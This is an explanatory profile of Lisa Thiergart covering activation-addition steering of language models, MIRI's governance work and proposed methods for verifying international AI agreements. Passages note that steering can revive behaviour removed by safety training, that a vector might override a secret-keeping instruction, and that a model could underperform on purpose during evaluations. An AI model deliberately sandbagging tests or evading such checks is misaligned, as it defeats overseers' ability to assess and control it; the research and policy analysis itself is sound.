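# Lisa Thiergart: activation steering, AI governance at MIRI, and AI security

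## Who is Lisa Thiergart, and what has she worked on?

Lisa Thiergart is a computer scientist who works on AI safety and security. She is the founder and chief executive of Security Level 5, an organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area that designs protection for frontier AI (the most capable current models) against attacks by the best-resourced states. Before that, she helped develop activation addition, a way to change a language model's output by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state. She also founded the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose leaders regard smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival.

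In early 2023 Thiergart was steering a single model by changing its internal activations. A year later she was studying how governments could check what AI developers do, and since 2025 she has worked on securing the data centres, networks and staff around the models. Nearly all of this is joint work, and she has published few opinion pieces, so what is known of her views comes mostly from co-authored papers and a couple of talks.

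### Career

Thiergart earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Technical University of Munich, then studied at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where she worked on machine learning for robots. *Lisa Thiergart*, a MIRI staff biography from her years there, lists "graduate studies" at Georgia Tech without naming a degree. It also lists an honours degree in technology management and some courses in medicine and neuroscience. In 2022 she took part in Entrepreneur First, a programme for people who want to start companies.

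She entered AI safety research through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors. There she worked with her mentor, Alex Turner, and others to develop activation addition. MATS's alumni page *Lisa Thiergart* lists her in the Summer 2023 cohort, but her own biographies list the programme's third round, MATS 3, and she had already joined MIRI by summer 2023. When MIRI announced her appointment that October, it said she had spent eight months at MATS, which suggests she started around the end of 2022.

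MIRI hired Thiergart as research manager to plan research strategy, run existing projects and build new teams. In February 2024 she founded the Technical Governance Team and became its research lead, as part of MIRI's wider turn from technical research towards policy and public communication. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) lists only Thiergart and Peter Barnett as members, with a plan to grow to five to eight people by the end of the year. The team's first tasks included finding weak points in Responsible Scaling Policies (AI companies' own commitments to add safeguards as their models grow more capable) and answering requests for comment from bodies such as the EU and the UN. Thiergart also became a technical adviser on the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI.

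She appears to have left MIRI around spring 2025, since the staff biography from her next employer, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), *Lisa Thiergart*, lists two years at MIRI, and she had a new role by 30 May 2025. In a conference talk that day, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she introduced herself as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, then a group of around 40 people from across the industry. Her co-lead was Philip Reiner, chief executive of IST, the nonprofit that housed the project. "SL5" is short for Security Level 5, the highest of five grades of protection that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, set out for AI developers.

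The task force has since become a separate organisation, probably during 2026. A grant page from that year, Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, still lists her as a senior director at IST, while a MATS biography that includes a 2026 fellowship lists her as founder and chief executive of Security Level 5. In May 2026 the group published its main document so far, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), on which she is the first of six authors. The group is also building a prototype data centre with frontier AI companies, according to MATS's call for research fellows, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

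Older biographies that describe earlier posts as current are still online, so she appears to be at MIRI, IST and Security Level 5 all at once. Her link with Oxford is also a little unclear. The Foresight grant page lists her as a DPhil (doctoral) student in AI security there, while the university's page, Oxford AIGI's *Lisa Thiergart*, lists her as a "DPhil Affiliate".

### Neurotechnology and whole brain emulation

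While at MATS, Thiergart also looked into whether brain science could help with AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour fit human values and intentions. Neurotechnology means tools that measure the brain, alter how it works or connect to it. A brain-computer interface carries signals between a brain and a machine. Whole brain emulation would reproduce a brain's structure and function in software, which nobody has yet done for a human brain.

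In January 2023 she and Sumner Norman, a neurotechnology researcher, held a two-hour workshop on the question for 16 researchers and specialists. Thiergart and Norman (2023), in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, sorted the participants' ideas into six groups:

- Brain recordings as training data. Text and images capture only a small part of what people think and value. A very large collection of brain data might let researchers work out how brains represent values and then put those values into a model, possibly by activation engineering, the family of methods to which activation addition belongs.
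- Enhancing people, for instance through brain-to-brain communication between AI researchers, so that they solve the alignment problem sooner.
- Studying how humans come to have values, in order to train AI systems in a similar way.
- "Cyborgism", which means weaving human and machine thinking together. One proposal was to steer a model with recordings of people thinking about good things, much as users now steer it with text.
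- Whole brain emulation. An emulated person would inherit human values along with human thought, and a team of emulated researchers might work on alignment free of biological limits.
- Brain signals as a reward. An AI system in training would receive its score from people's measured reactions to what it does or proposes to do.

Participants then ranked the groups by development time, cost, feasibility and likely benefit to alignment. The approaches they expected to help most were also the slowest and least feasible. Cyborgism was an exception, because they thought it hard and slow without a matching benefit. These rankings are weak evidence because they record a few people's opinions from part of a short meeting, and the organisers quickly filled in the cost ranking themselves after nobody joined the group working on it.

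The reasoning in the write-up is more useful than the scores, and most of it is about whether neurotechnology would be ready before artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). If AGI arrives first, the effort comes too late to matter. Neurotechnology depends on new hardware, which has historically improved more slowly than software. Implants have to be safe and durable inside a body and pass ethical review and medical regulation. On the other hand, much of the technology has medical and commercial uses, so investors with no interest in alignment might fund it, though they would want access to the results, which makes it harder to keep anything confidential.

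Confidentiality matters here because a discovery could make AI more capable without making it safer. Thiergart and Norman suggest that work that adds more to capability than to safety should perhaps not count as alignment research at all. They also argue against staking everything on one expensive approach, such as whole brain emulation, because the alternatives would be far behind if it failed. They recommend exploring many approaches cheaply while so little is known, and not moving substantial money away from other alignment research until the obstacles are clearer. The post carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any single author's view, so it is better evidence of what Thiergart thought worth investigating than of what she believed.

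Readers raised a few objections. One argued that most of the interesting proposals need a great many precise connections to the brain, perhaps millions, and that electrodes cannot safely provide them. A co-author agreed, saying that electrode devices that might be in human use within five years would record from hundreds or thousands of neurons, or tens of thousands at best. The co-author added that the Utah array, a common research implant, destroys roughly 200 neurons for each one it records, while recording a whole brain would require destroying none.

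The author also estimated that electrodes could record every neuron in a human brain by 2104, if the count starts at 10,000 and doubles every 7.4 years. That date is too early because of an arithmetic error. Going from 10,000 neurons to 100 billion takes about 23 doublings, or some 170 years, which puts the date in the 2190s. Other recording methods, such as ultrasound and light, do less harm, but light scatters in tissue and ultrasound is still too coarse to pick out single cells.

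Two other replies were more hopeful. A reader attending a second workshop with the authors said they had just discussed there that a reward signal need not be precise. A crude measure of fear or disgust, taken from many people with a cheap headset or even a watch, might be more trustworthy than feedback from another AI system, and researchers could test that with existing equipment. Another reader thought the write-up undersold cyborgism, because ordinary software that helps alignment researchers work faster also counts, needs no implant and can pay for itself.

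The second workshop, held near Oxford on 22 and 23 May 2023, was about whole brain emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) argues that software based directly on a human brain should have human values from the start, so if emulation came early enough, the world would have some trustworthy software minds before it had untrustworthy ones. The organisers said this case holds only if AGI is not very close, a concerted effort could speed emulation up a great deal, and the speed-up would not create new dangers.

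Thiergart gave a talk there called "Alignment Perspectives". According to Foresight's summary, which is not a transcript, she acknowledged that emulation might be useful for alignment but focused on the regulation, moral objections, high costs and limited capital that could hold it back. She listed emulation itself as a possible threat and wanted its technical insights kept confidential. She also said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five, and that the leading AI companies' published alignment strategies lacked adequate safeguards.

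That shorter estimate weakens the case for emulation, whose first condition was that there be enough time. Thiergart was still "very interested" in emulation later in 2023, according to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a short first-person biography, and MIRI's biography lists it as a side interest. But her main work has been on other subjects, and the reasons she now gives for that work also concern time. Security Level 5 aims for AI companies to have protection against state attackers by 2028, which is also five years after the Oxford talk. The Foresight grant page says one of the project's aims is to contain AI systems that escape human control, and so "buy time" for technical work on alignment.

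### Tokens, weights, activations and compute

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that turns some numbers into others. Before the model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. The model then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

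The calculation happens in stages called layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. When a layer receives a vector *x*, it computes an update *u* from *x* and the vectors at earlier positions, then passes *x + u* to the next layer. In GPT-2 XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019, each vector holds 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can add another vector partway through, and the later layers will process the sum.

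A model's weights are the numbers that define it. They are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input, so they change with the input. They include the residual stream.

Training sets a model's weights. The model predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text, and usually train the model further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. Activation addition works during inference, so it needs no retraining and stops having any effect once the researcher stops adding the vector.

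The weights are also a target for theft, because anyone who copies the files has the model without paying to train it. Thiergart pointed out in her 2025 talk that a thief can then remove the safety training.

Compute means both the specialised chips that do these calculations and the amount of calculation they do. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, mostly in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Proposals for governing AI often start with the hardware because a building full of chips is much harder to hide than code, which can be copied in seconds.

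## How does activation addition steer a model, and how well does it work?

Activation addition steers a model by adding a vector to its residual stream. To get the vector, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The method takes little compute and is good at changing the topic of a text. It is less good at making text kinder or less toxic, and several other methods now do this better.

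### The maze experiments

The idea for activation addition came from work on a network that solves mazes. Another research group had trained the network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. In early 2023 Turner's group at MATS looked for ways to control where the mouse went without retraining the network.

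They ran the network on the same maze twice, once with cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. This gave a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers, taken from about halfway through the network. They subtracted that vector from the activations at every step the mouse took. At the fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the top right, the median probability of taking the cheese path fell from 81% to 3% across 100 mazes.

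Turner found a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, and it also worked in combination with the cheese vector. Adding random numbers of about the same size as the cheese vector made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect depended on the particular vector.

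Neither vector works in reverse. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that adding the cheese vector does not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector does not keep it out of the corner. One explanation is that the cheese vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a certain spot but has little effect on how strongly it pursues cheese. If the network already detects the cheese, a stronger signal would add nothing. This would also explain why the vector works in another maze only when the cheese is in nearly the same place.

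Turner nonetheless conjectured that such arithmetic could "deeply modify" properties that matter for alignment, for instance by adding a "niceness vector" to a language model. He first estimated a 60% chance that it could quickly change a language model's values, lowered this to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, then raised it to 65% after further results.

Thiergart had a small part in the maze work. She independently analysed the mouse's pull towards the top right, and had searched for a top-right vector before Turner found one. She is not one of the maze paper's six authors, but its acknowledgements mention her comments on a draft and her help organising the project. A post announcing the paper, *Paper*, also acknowledges her help with funding.

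### The method step by step

Results on GPT-2 XL followed on 13 May 2023, six weeks after the top-right vector, according to LessWrong's *Activation Engineering*, a topic page on the forum where the team published both. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, then set the method out as an algorithm, ActAdd:

1. Choose a prompt with the property you want in the output and a second prompt with the opposite property, or a blank one. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
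2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer *l*. Call the recorded activations *h₊* and *h₋*.
3. Subtract them to get the steering vector, *h₊ − h₋*. It has a separate set of numbers for each token position.
4. Choose an injection coefficient *c*, which sets the strength of the effect.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer *l*, where its residual stream is *h*. Replace *h* with *h + c(h₊ − h₋)*, starting at the first position, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

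A simplified example helps here. Suppose the residual stream held one number at each position instead of 1,600. The prompt "I love dogs" has four positions, because the software puts a start-of-text marker in front of the three words. The prompt "wedding" has two, and its recorded values just before layer 6 are −10 and 36. Adding them to the first two positions of "I love dogs" gives:

| Values entering layer 6 | Start marker | I | love | dogs |
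|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Coefficient 1 | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |
| Coefficient 2 | −30 | 92 | 35 | 5 |

A coefficient of 2 doubles the added values to −20 and 72. The last two positions don't change at layer 6, but later layers pass information forward from earlier positions, so the wedding signal can still affect the model's next word. The example leaves out the second prompt. If it were included, the value at the start marker wouldn't change, because both prompts begin with the same marker and the difference there is zero.

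When the team added the activations for "Love" alone, GPT-2 XL's output was not very loving. Also subtracting those for "Hate" worked much better, probably because it removes what the prompts share and leaves mostly their contrast. With "Love" minus "Hate" added at layer 6 and a coefficient of 5, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Without steering, it wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen".

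These examples make the method look slightly better than it is, because the team generated three outputs for each demonstration and showed the best. The team also reported that an hour of trying produced no vector that made the model speak French, and that a vector meant to make it follow the word "goose" with a set phrase produced gibberish. Lee et al. (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, later made conditional behaviour possible, so that a model can follow a rule such as refusing if the input is about hate speech and still answer other requests normally.

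The right coefficient is also hard to predict. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 ruined the grammar of the model's output, while an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector with a coefficient of 2,000 left the text fairly readable. The team could not explain the difference.

### Thiergart's contribution

The method was Turner's idea. According to the paper, Thiergart contributed the idea of varying the position of the addition, the experiment that tested it, and work on the theory of how and why steering works. She also helped manage the project, according to the post announcing the paper. Monte MacDiarmid wrote most of the main code, and David Udell and Gavin Leech did much of the writing.

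Thiergart's experiment tested where in the prompt to add the steering vector. The vector usually covers fewer tokens than the user's prompt, so a researcher can add it at the front, in the middle or at the end. Thiergart used the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", with a vector for "wedding" minus a blank, at layer 6 with a coefficient of 1. She generated 100 continuations for each placement and counted the wedding-related words. Continuations averaged 0.70 such words with the vector at the front, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end.

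The later placements therefore had a stronger effect, but adding the vector at the very end often broke the grammar. The model predicts its next word from the last position, so it can't blend a vector added there with the rest of the sentence. In a related check with a coefficient of 4, the most likely next words after "said" included "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer". As a reader pointed out, those words naturally follow "wedding", and the model was completing that word instead of the sentence.

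This finding is useful for applying the method, but it comes from one prompt and one topic, and the gap between 0.81 and 0.87 could easily be chance. The team kept the vector at the front in its main experiments. Inference-time intervention, a similar method that another group developed independently, instead adds the same vector at every position.

### Tests of topic and knowledge

The clearest success was in changing the topic. The team reused Thiergart's "friend" prompt, generated 200 continuations for each layer, and checked how often they were about weddings. Adding the vector at layer 6 worked best, with more than 90% of outputs about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

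That prompt made the task easier, because the team chose it to give the model an opening to mention weddings. A broader test used single words for a range of topics and had another language model judge 1,000 outputs for each. Relevance rose on every topic, but only by 5 to 25%.

The team also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. If a wedding vector works as intended, the model should predict text about weddings better and other text no worse. In a sample of 300,000 web documents, perplexity fell by about 4% on those with the most wedding words and barely changed on those with none.

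The team tested whether steering differs from prompting by comparing it with putting the word "weddings" at the start of the text, using sentences about the wedding and shipping industries. Steering cut perplexity on the wedding sentences by 12.5%, and adding the word cut it by 11%. On the shipping sentences, steering made almost no difference, while adding the word raised perplexity by 13%. Steering was therefore more selective than adding the word, but the test did not try a full instruction, which a good prompt writer would use.

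To check whether steering damaged the model's general knowledge, the team tested it on 29,774 fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the answer is "water". The right word was among the model's top guesses about as often with the wedding vector as without it. The team did not test whether steering harms reasoning.

### The withdrawn claim

Changing tone is harder, and the paper's claims about it have changed. The October 2024 version says that activation addition achieved state-of-the-art results in reducing toxic language and in turning negative text positive. The second claim rests on an unfair comparison, because activation addition succeeded 67% of the time with a Llama 3 model, while the best rival method succeeded 62% of the time with OPT, an older model. With OPT, activation addition succeeded only 56% of the time, though its text was much more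 fluent than the rival's.

Turner and colleagues withdrew the claim in a revision for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They explained that stronger methods had since come out and that their own standardised tests showed no consistent advantage. The revised tests used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts, and on posts from /pol/, a notoriously offensive message board. To test sentiment, they had the model continue film reviews in the opposite mood.

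| Test | No steering | Activation addition | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | .127 | .101 | .090 |
| Toxicity, /pol/ (lower is better) | .323 | .305 | .205 |
| Positive to negative (higher is better) | .207 | .395 | .471 |
| Negative to positive (higher is better) | .200 | .349 | .459 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, activation addition does about as well as most of the alternatives. On /pol/ it comes last of the six methods and makes the text much less fluent. Disfluency, measured as the output's perplexity under a language model, rises from 19.3 to 48.0. The best method scores 18.7.

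Activation addition works better for steering sentiment, where it beats prompting, which succeeded about a quarter of the time in each direction. But it again makes the text less fluent, raising disfluency from about 18 to 29, whereas prompting barely reduces fluency.

The method that performed best in all four tests needs several trained models and a classifier, while activation addition needs only two short prompts and no training. This simplicity makes activation addition attractive for quick experiments, but it is a weaker argument for using it in a finished product, where the developer can spend more on preparation and users will notice bad writing. The October 2024 text is still online, so the old claim still circulates.

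### Later evidence on reliability

The work helped start a field. The name "activation engineering" is still used, alongside the broader term "representation engineering", which Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues survey in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025). According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering is appealing because it usually needs less data than further training, leaves the weights unchanged and takes little compute to run.

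The main successor is contrastive activation addition, which Nina Panickssery developed with Turner and others. It averages the difference over many pairs of examples, while the original method uses one pair. Averaging should help because a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate", also differs in unintended ways, and these unintended differences tend to cancel out over many pairs.

It does not solve the reliability problem, however. Hao et al. (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found little further benefit from using more than about 80 examples. The vectors worked reliably only on inputs similar to the ones that produced them, and they made the model worse at predicting text overall. Hostile inputs could reverse the intended behaviour. These are serious weaknesses in a safety measure, which has to work on unexpected requests and against people trying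 to defeat it. But steering did less damage to larger models, which is encouraging because most of the original experiments used small ones.

Results also vary from one model to another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found substantial variation. They did not test activation addition, but its results vary by model too. When Turner's team moved from GPT-2 XL to a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector still worked, but the anger vector didn't, nor did vectors meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome or stop it describing injuries.

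People can also use steering to make a model behave badly. The team's demonstrations include vectors for anger and conspiracy theories, and the October 2024 paper warns that the technique might bring back behaviour that safety training had only made unlikely. Anyone with a copy of the weights can steer a model this way, but customers who use it through a company's servers generally can't, because they have no access to its activations.

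### Does steering show that models use linear features?

Turner and colleagues also concluded that a language model represents a property such as "loving" as a direction in its activations, and that this direction stays roughly the same across many inputs. Researchers call such a direction a linear feature.

Earlier evidence for linear features came mostly from probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model might never use it. Steering changes the activations themselves. If adding a direction makes the output more loving, the later layers must respond to that direction in some way, so steering is better evidence of cause and effect.

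Several of the team's checks support these claims. Adding a random vector as large as the anger vector, with a coefficient of 1, made no visible difference to the kind of text the model wrote. Taking the vectors for the words "Anger" and "Calm" before any layer had processed them, and adding those at layer 20, did not help either. The useful direction therefore depends on processing in the earlier layers. A love vector and a wedding vector could also take effect at the same time, as expected if each had its own direction.

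There is weaker evidence that the model normally uses these directions. At a coefficient of 10, the anger vector is almost ten times as large as the activations it is added to, so the team estimates that it makes up about 90% of the resulting residual stream. Responses from a model so far from its usual state may reveal little about how it handles ordinary prompts. A sensible follow-up would be to remove the direction from normal activations and see whether the model loses the property.

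It is also unclear what a vector represents. The cheese vector looked at first like an adjustable motivation, but it seems instead to keep the model from detecting the cheese. Similarly, "Love" minus "Hate" might represent general pleasantness, or a style of writing that goes with affection. Hao et al. found that the averaged vectors steer reliably only on familiar inputs. If that is true of steering in general, the direction may not be as constant as the argument requires.

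The experiments show that some directions affect what a model writes, at least in the cases the team tried, but not that models represent most properties this way. The paper limits its causal claim to those cases.

Turner has been more confident about his original conjecture, and wrote in 2024 that it "seems true". Whether it is true depends on how much weight one puts on "deeply". Making GPT-2 XL write about weddings is a much smaller change than altering what a capable model is trying to do. In 2023 he described a harder test that another researcher had suggested to him. A model would be instructed to keep a secret unless it was given a password, and researchers would then look for a vector that made it reveal the secret in many different situations. He thought a competent team had a 65% chance of finding one within eight months. Success would be much better evidence for the conjecture,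 because the vector would have to override an instruction the model would otherwise follow.

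## How could governments check an agreement to limit AI?

Governments could count AI chips, inspect data centres, re-run samples of the work the chips have done, and test each other's models. Thiergart and Aaron Scher, a colleague at MIRI, described these methods in a November 2024 report. Inspectors could use some of them almost immediately if countries let them in. The methods that protect secrets better need years of research, and no method helps unless governments want an agreement.

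### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI began in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment. By the end of 2020 its leaders thought their latest research programme had largely failed.

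In its 2024 Mission and Strategy Update, MIRI gave two reasons for making policy its priority. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 was more capable than some of them had expected. They had also become a little more hopeful about governments. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and at a US Senate forum the majority leader had asked the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's leaders still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan that they knew of was even less likely to succeed.

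MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of careless or malicious hands. Stewart wrote that this could take "a very long time". MIRI does not intend the halt to last forever, since it would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built such systems.

If governments won't agree to a halt yet, MIRI's second choice is an "off switch": the laws and technology to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, in case governments later decide they must. Preparing one doesn't commit anyone to using it, so people who disagree about the danger could still support it. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* lists the off switch as one of the four aims of the team Thiergart founded, along with international coordination, better security and better regulation.

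MIRI made the case for a halt, and Thiergart disagreed with part of its new strategy. In a footnote to the update, she agreed that communication and policy work could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's strength and should remain a substantial part of its work. She wanted more technical research to support regulation, such as work on safety standards, and wanted arguments to be aimed at government scientists, regulators and AI companies instead of the general public. She also expected persuading companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

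Some readers disputed MIRI's pessimism about alignment. One argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions, so their failure is weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved. The reader added that physicists were similarly stuck before Einstein, and then progress came suddenly. A defender of MIRI's position conceded that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't expect alignment to come too late. Much of the case for a halt therefore depends on a forecast that nobody can test in advance.

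### Tracking the chips

An off switch needs a way to check that other countries have stopped too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Thiergart led the research, supplied the initial ideas and some of the mechanisms, and did some editing. Scher did most of the analysis and writing. The report gives their own views, not MIRI's.

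They assume a country might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They start with chips because nobody can train a frontier model without them. Each country would declare its AI data centres and register the chips inside. Foreign inspectors would visit, check a random sample, and install cameras to make sure nobody removed chips. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar monitoring under START, their 1991 nuclear arms treaty.

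New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions already in use are harder to trace because nobody has kept a central record of them.

A country might hide some of its chips in a secret data centre. Satellites can spot large buildings, but data centres are hard to tell apart from other industrial sites. Power use is not a sure sign either, because running 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips takes about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, with spies and whistleblowers as a backup.

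Governments could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Suppose the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the message. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, and light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip must be within about 1,500 km of the server. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Using several servers narrows down the area.

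However, anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device near the server and answer from there. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would withstand an attack by a state that physically possessed the chip. They thought that developing more secure chips would take at least two years, and that replacing enough of the old ones would then take over a year.

A faster option is to put a small secure processor next to an existing chip and seal both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. This is one form of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The estimated time is one to two years for development and another for production and fitting. Each side would also have to be confident that the other hadn't built in a secret way around the controls. Thiergart has stayed interested in FlexHEGs. Posting on LessWrong as lisathiergart, she listed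 them among the projects she wanted to fund in 2025, when she had a grant budget of up to 100k.

### Checking for large training runs

The location of a chip doesn't show what it is being used for. Scher and Thiergart's second goal is to check that nobody trains a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. They chose this rule because it is easier to define and check than a ban on "dangerous" AI. They don't think it is ideal, because the size of a training run is only a rough guide to danger, and a model can become more dangerous through further training or heavy use afterwards.

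The simplest option is to cut power to AI chips, which outsiders could confirm by measuring electricity use. But that would also stop hospitals, businesses and everyone else from using existing AI. It is harder to let the chips run finished models while making sure they don't train large new ones.

One way is to log what the chips do in enough detail for someone to repeat it. Inspectors would pick random pieces of work, run them again in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that the results match. Suppose 1% of the logged pieces are illicit work under a false description, and that re-running one always exposes it. The chance that none of 300 random pieces is illicit is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors would find some illicit work about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% of the pieces were illicit, inspectors checking 300 pieces would find any just 26% of the time, and they would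 need to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

Sampling the log can't reveal work that nobody logged. Inspectors would also have to add up the verified work and compare the total with the most the chips could have done, to see whether they had enough spare capacity for a banned run. This is hard because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations might use 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a cheater could pass off other work as repetition.

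Secrecy is another obstacle, because the logs would contain code and weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The trusted data centre would in principle reveal only whether the work matched the log, but Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

They are more optimistic about a method that needs no access to code. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. Even for GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, a full set of corrections takes up about 3 gigabytes if each uses two bytes, while a page of text takes up a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions in text but could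 not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check, partly with cameras, that nobody added faster connections.

This would work with existing technology, but the limits might also block useful work with images and video. And researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, which could make the limits ineffective.

Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic from outside. Training usually produces different readings from answering questions, though a state could disguise training by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%. To make this harder, inspectors could briefly review the code while the chips do approved work, record the readings, and later look for departures from them.

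Two trends make this harder. Better training methods let a country spread a training run over many sites, so inspectors may have to watch data centres with only a few thousand chips, or even hundreds. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a limit that is strict enough today may be too loose in a few years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor more sites and restrict more harmless work.

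Chips that can run models but not train them would help governments check an agreement. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the report from March 2026, notes that the market for chips specialised in running models has grown since 2024. These chips would probably be inefficient at training, but a determined state might still train models on them. An agreement would need chips built specifically to prevent training, and ordinary buyers have little reason to want that restriction.

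### Testing each other's models

Countries might also agree to test each other's models, for instance to confirm that AI is advancing slowly. The inspectors must know they are testing the right model, since a country could submit a weak one and secretly use a stronger one. The developer also wants to keep the weights private, and the inspectors want the same for their questions.

A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only approved code, could help with both problems. It would calculate a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights and code during the test. Inspectors could compare this with the fingerprint of the model in everyday use, without seeing either model. Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in theory, but in 2024 Nvidia's version worked only on single chips and wasn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks. Fingerprints also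 can't reveal a stronger model that a country never declares. Spies might notice such a model if it were widely used in the economy or military, but probably not if it only helped with AI research or hacking.

Even a test of the right model might not show that it is safe. Thiergart wrote two papers on this problem with Peter Barnett in late 2024, *Declare and Justify* and *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*. Suppose a model fails a set of tasks related to making a biological weapon, and its developer concludes that it is safe to release. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

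- The developer has thought of all the serious ways the model could cause harm, including those unrelated to biology.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real thing.
- The testers got the model's best performance. Someone with better prompts, extra training or more time might get further, and a model could underperform on purpose.

If developers also use the result to predict that the next model will be safe, they have to assume that its abilities won't jump unexpectedly.

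Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions. In their view, development should stop if the tests show unacceptable danger or the developer can't justify the assumptions. They also think many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified. A strict version of their rule might therefore halt much of frontier development, even if no test had found anything dangerous. This is closer to MIRI's position than her footnote was, although a developer could avoid the halt with better evidence.

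The second paper is more specific about what tests can do. A model that completes a dangerous task has at least that much ability, but when a model fails, the testers may just not have found the right approach. Tests can still catch a dangerous model, but a model's failure to complete a dangerous task isn't proof that it's safe, especially when a foreign government has a reason to hide what its model can do.

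This problem has probably grown since 2024. MIRI wrote in its 2026 summary that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, though an agreement to slow down might let evaluators catch up.

### How close are these methods to use?

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and put into use, counting from late 2024:

| Method | Time | Feasibility |
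|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres and counting chips | Under 1 year | High |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Under 1 year | High |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | High |
| Locating chips by reply time | 2–4 years | High |
| Re-running logged work | 1–5 years | Medium |
| Confirming that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years | Medium |
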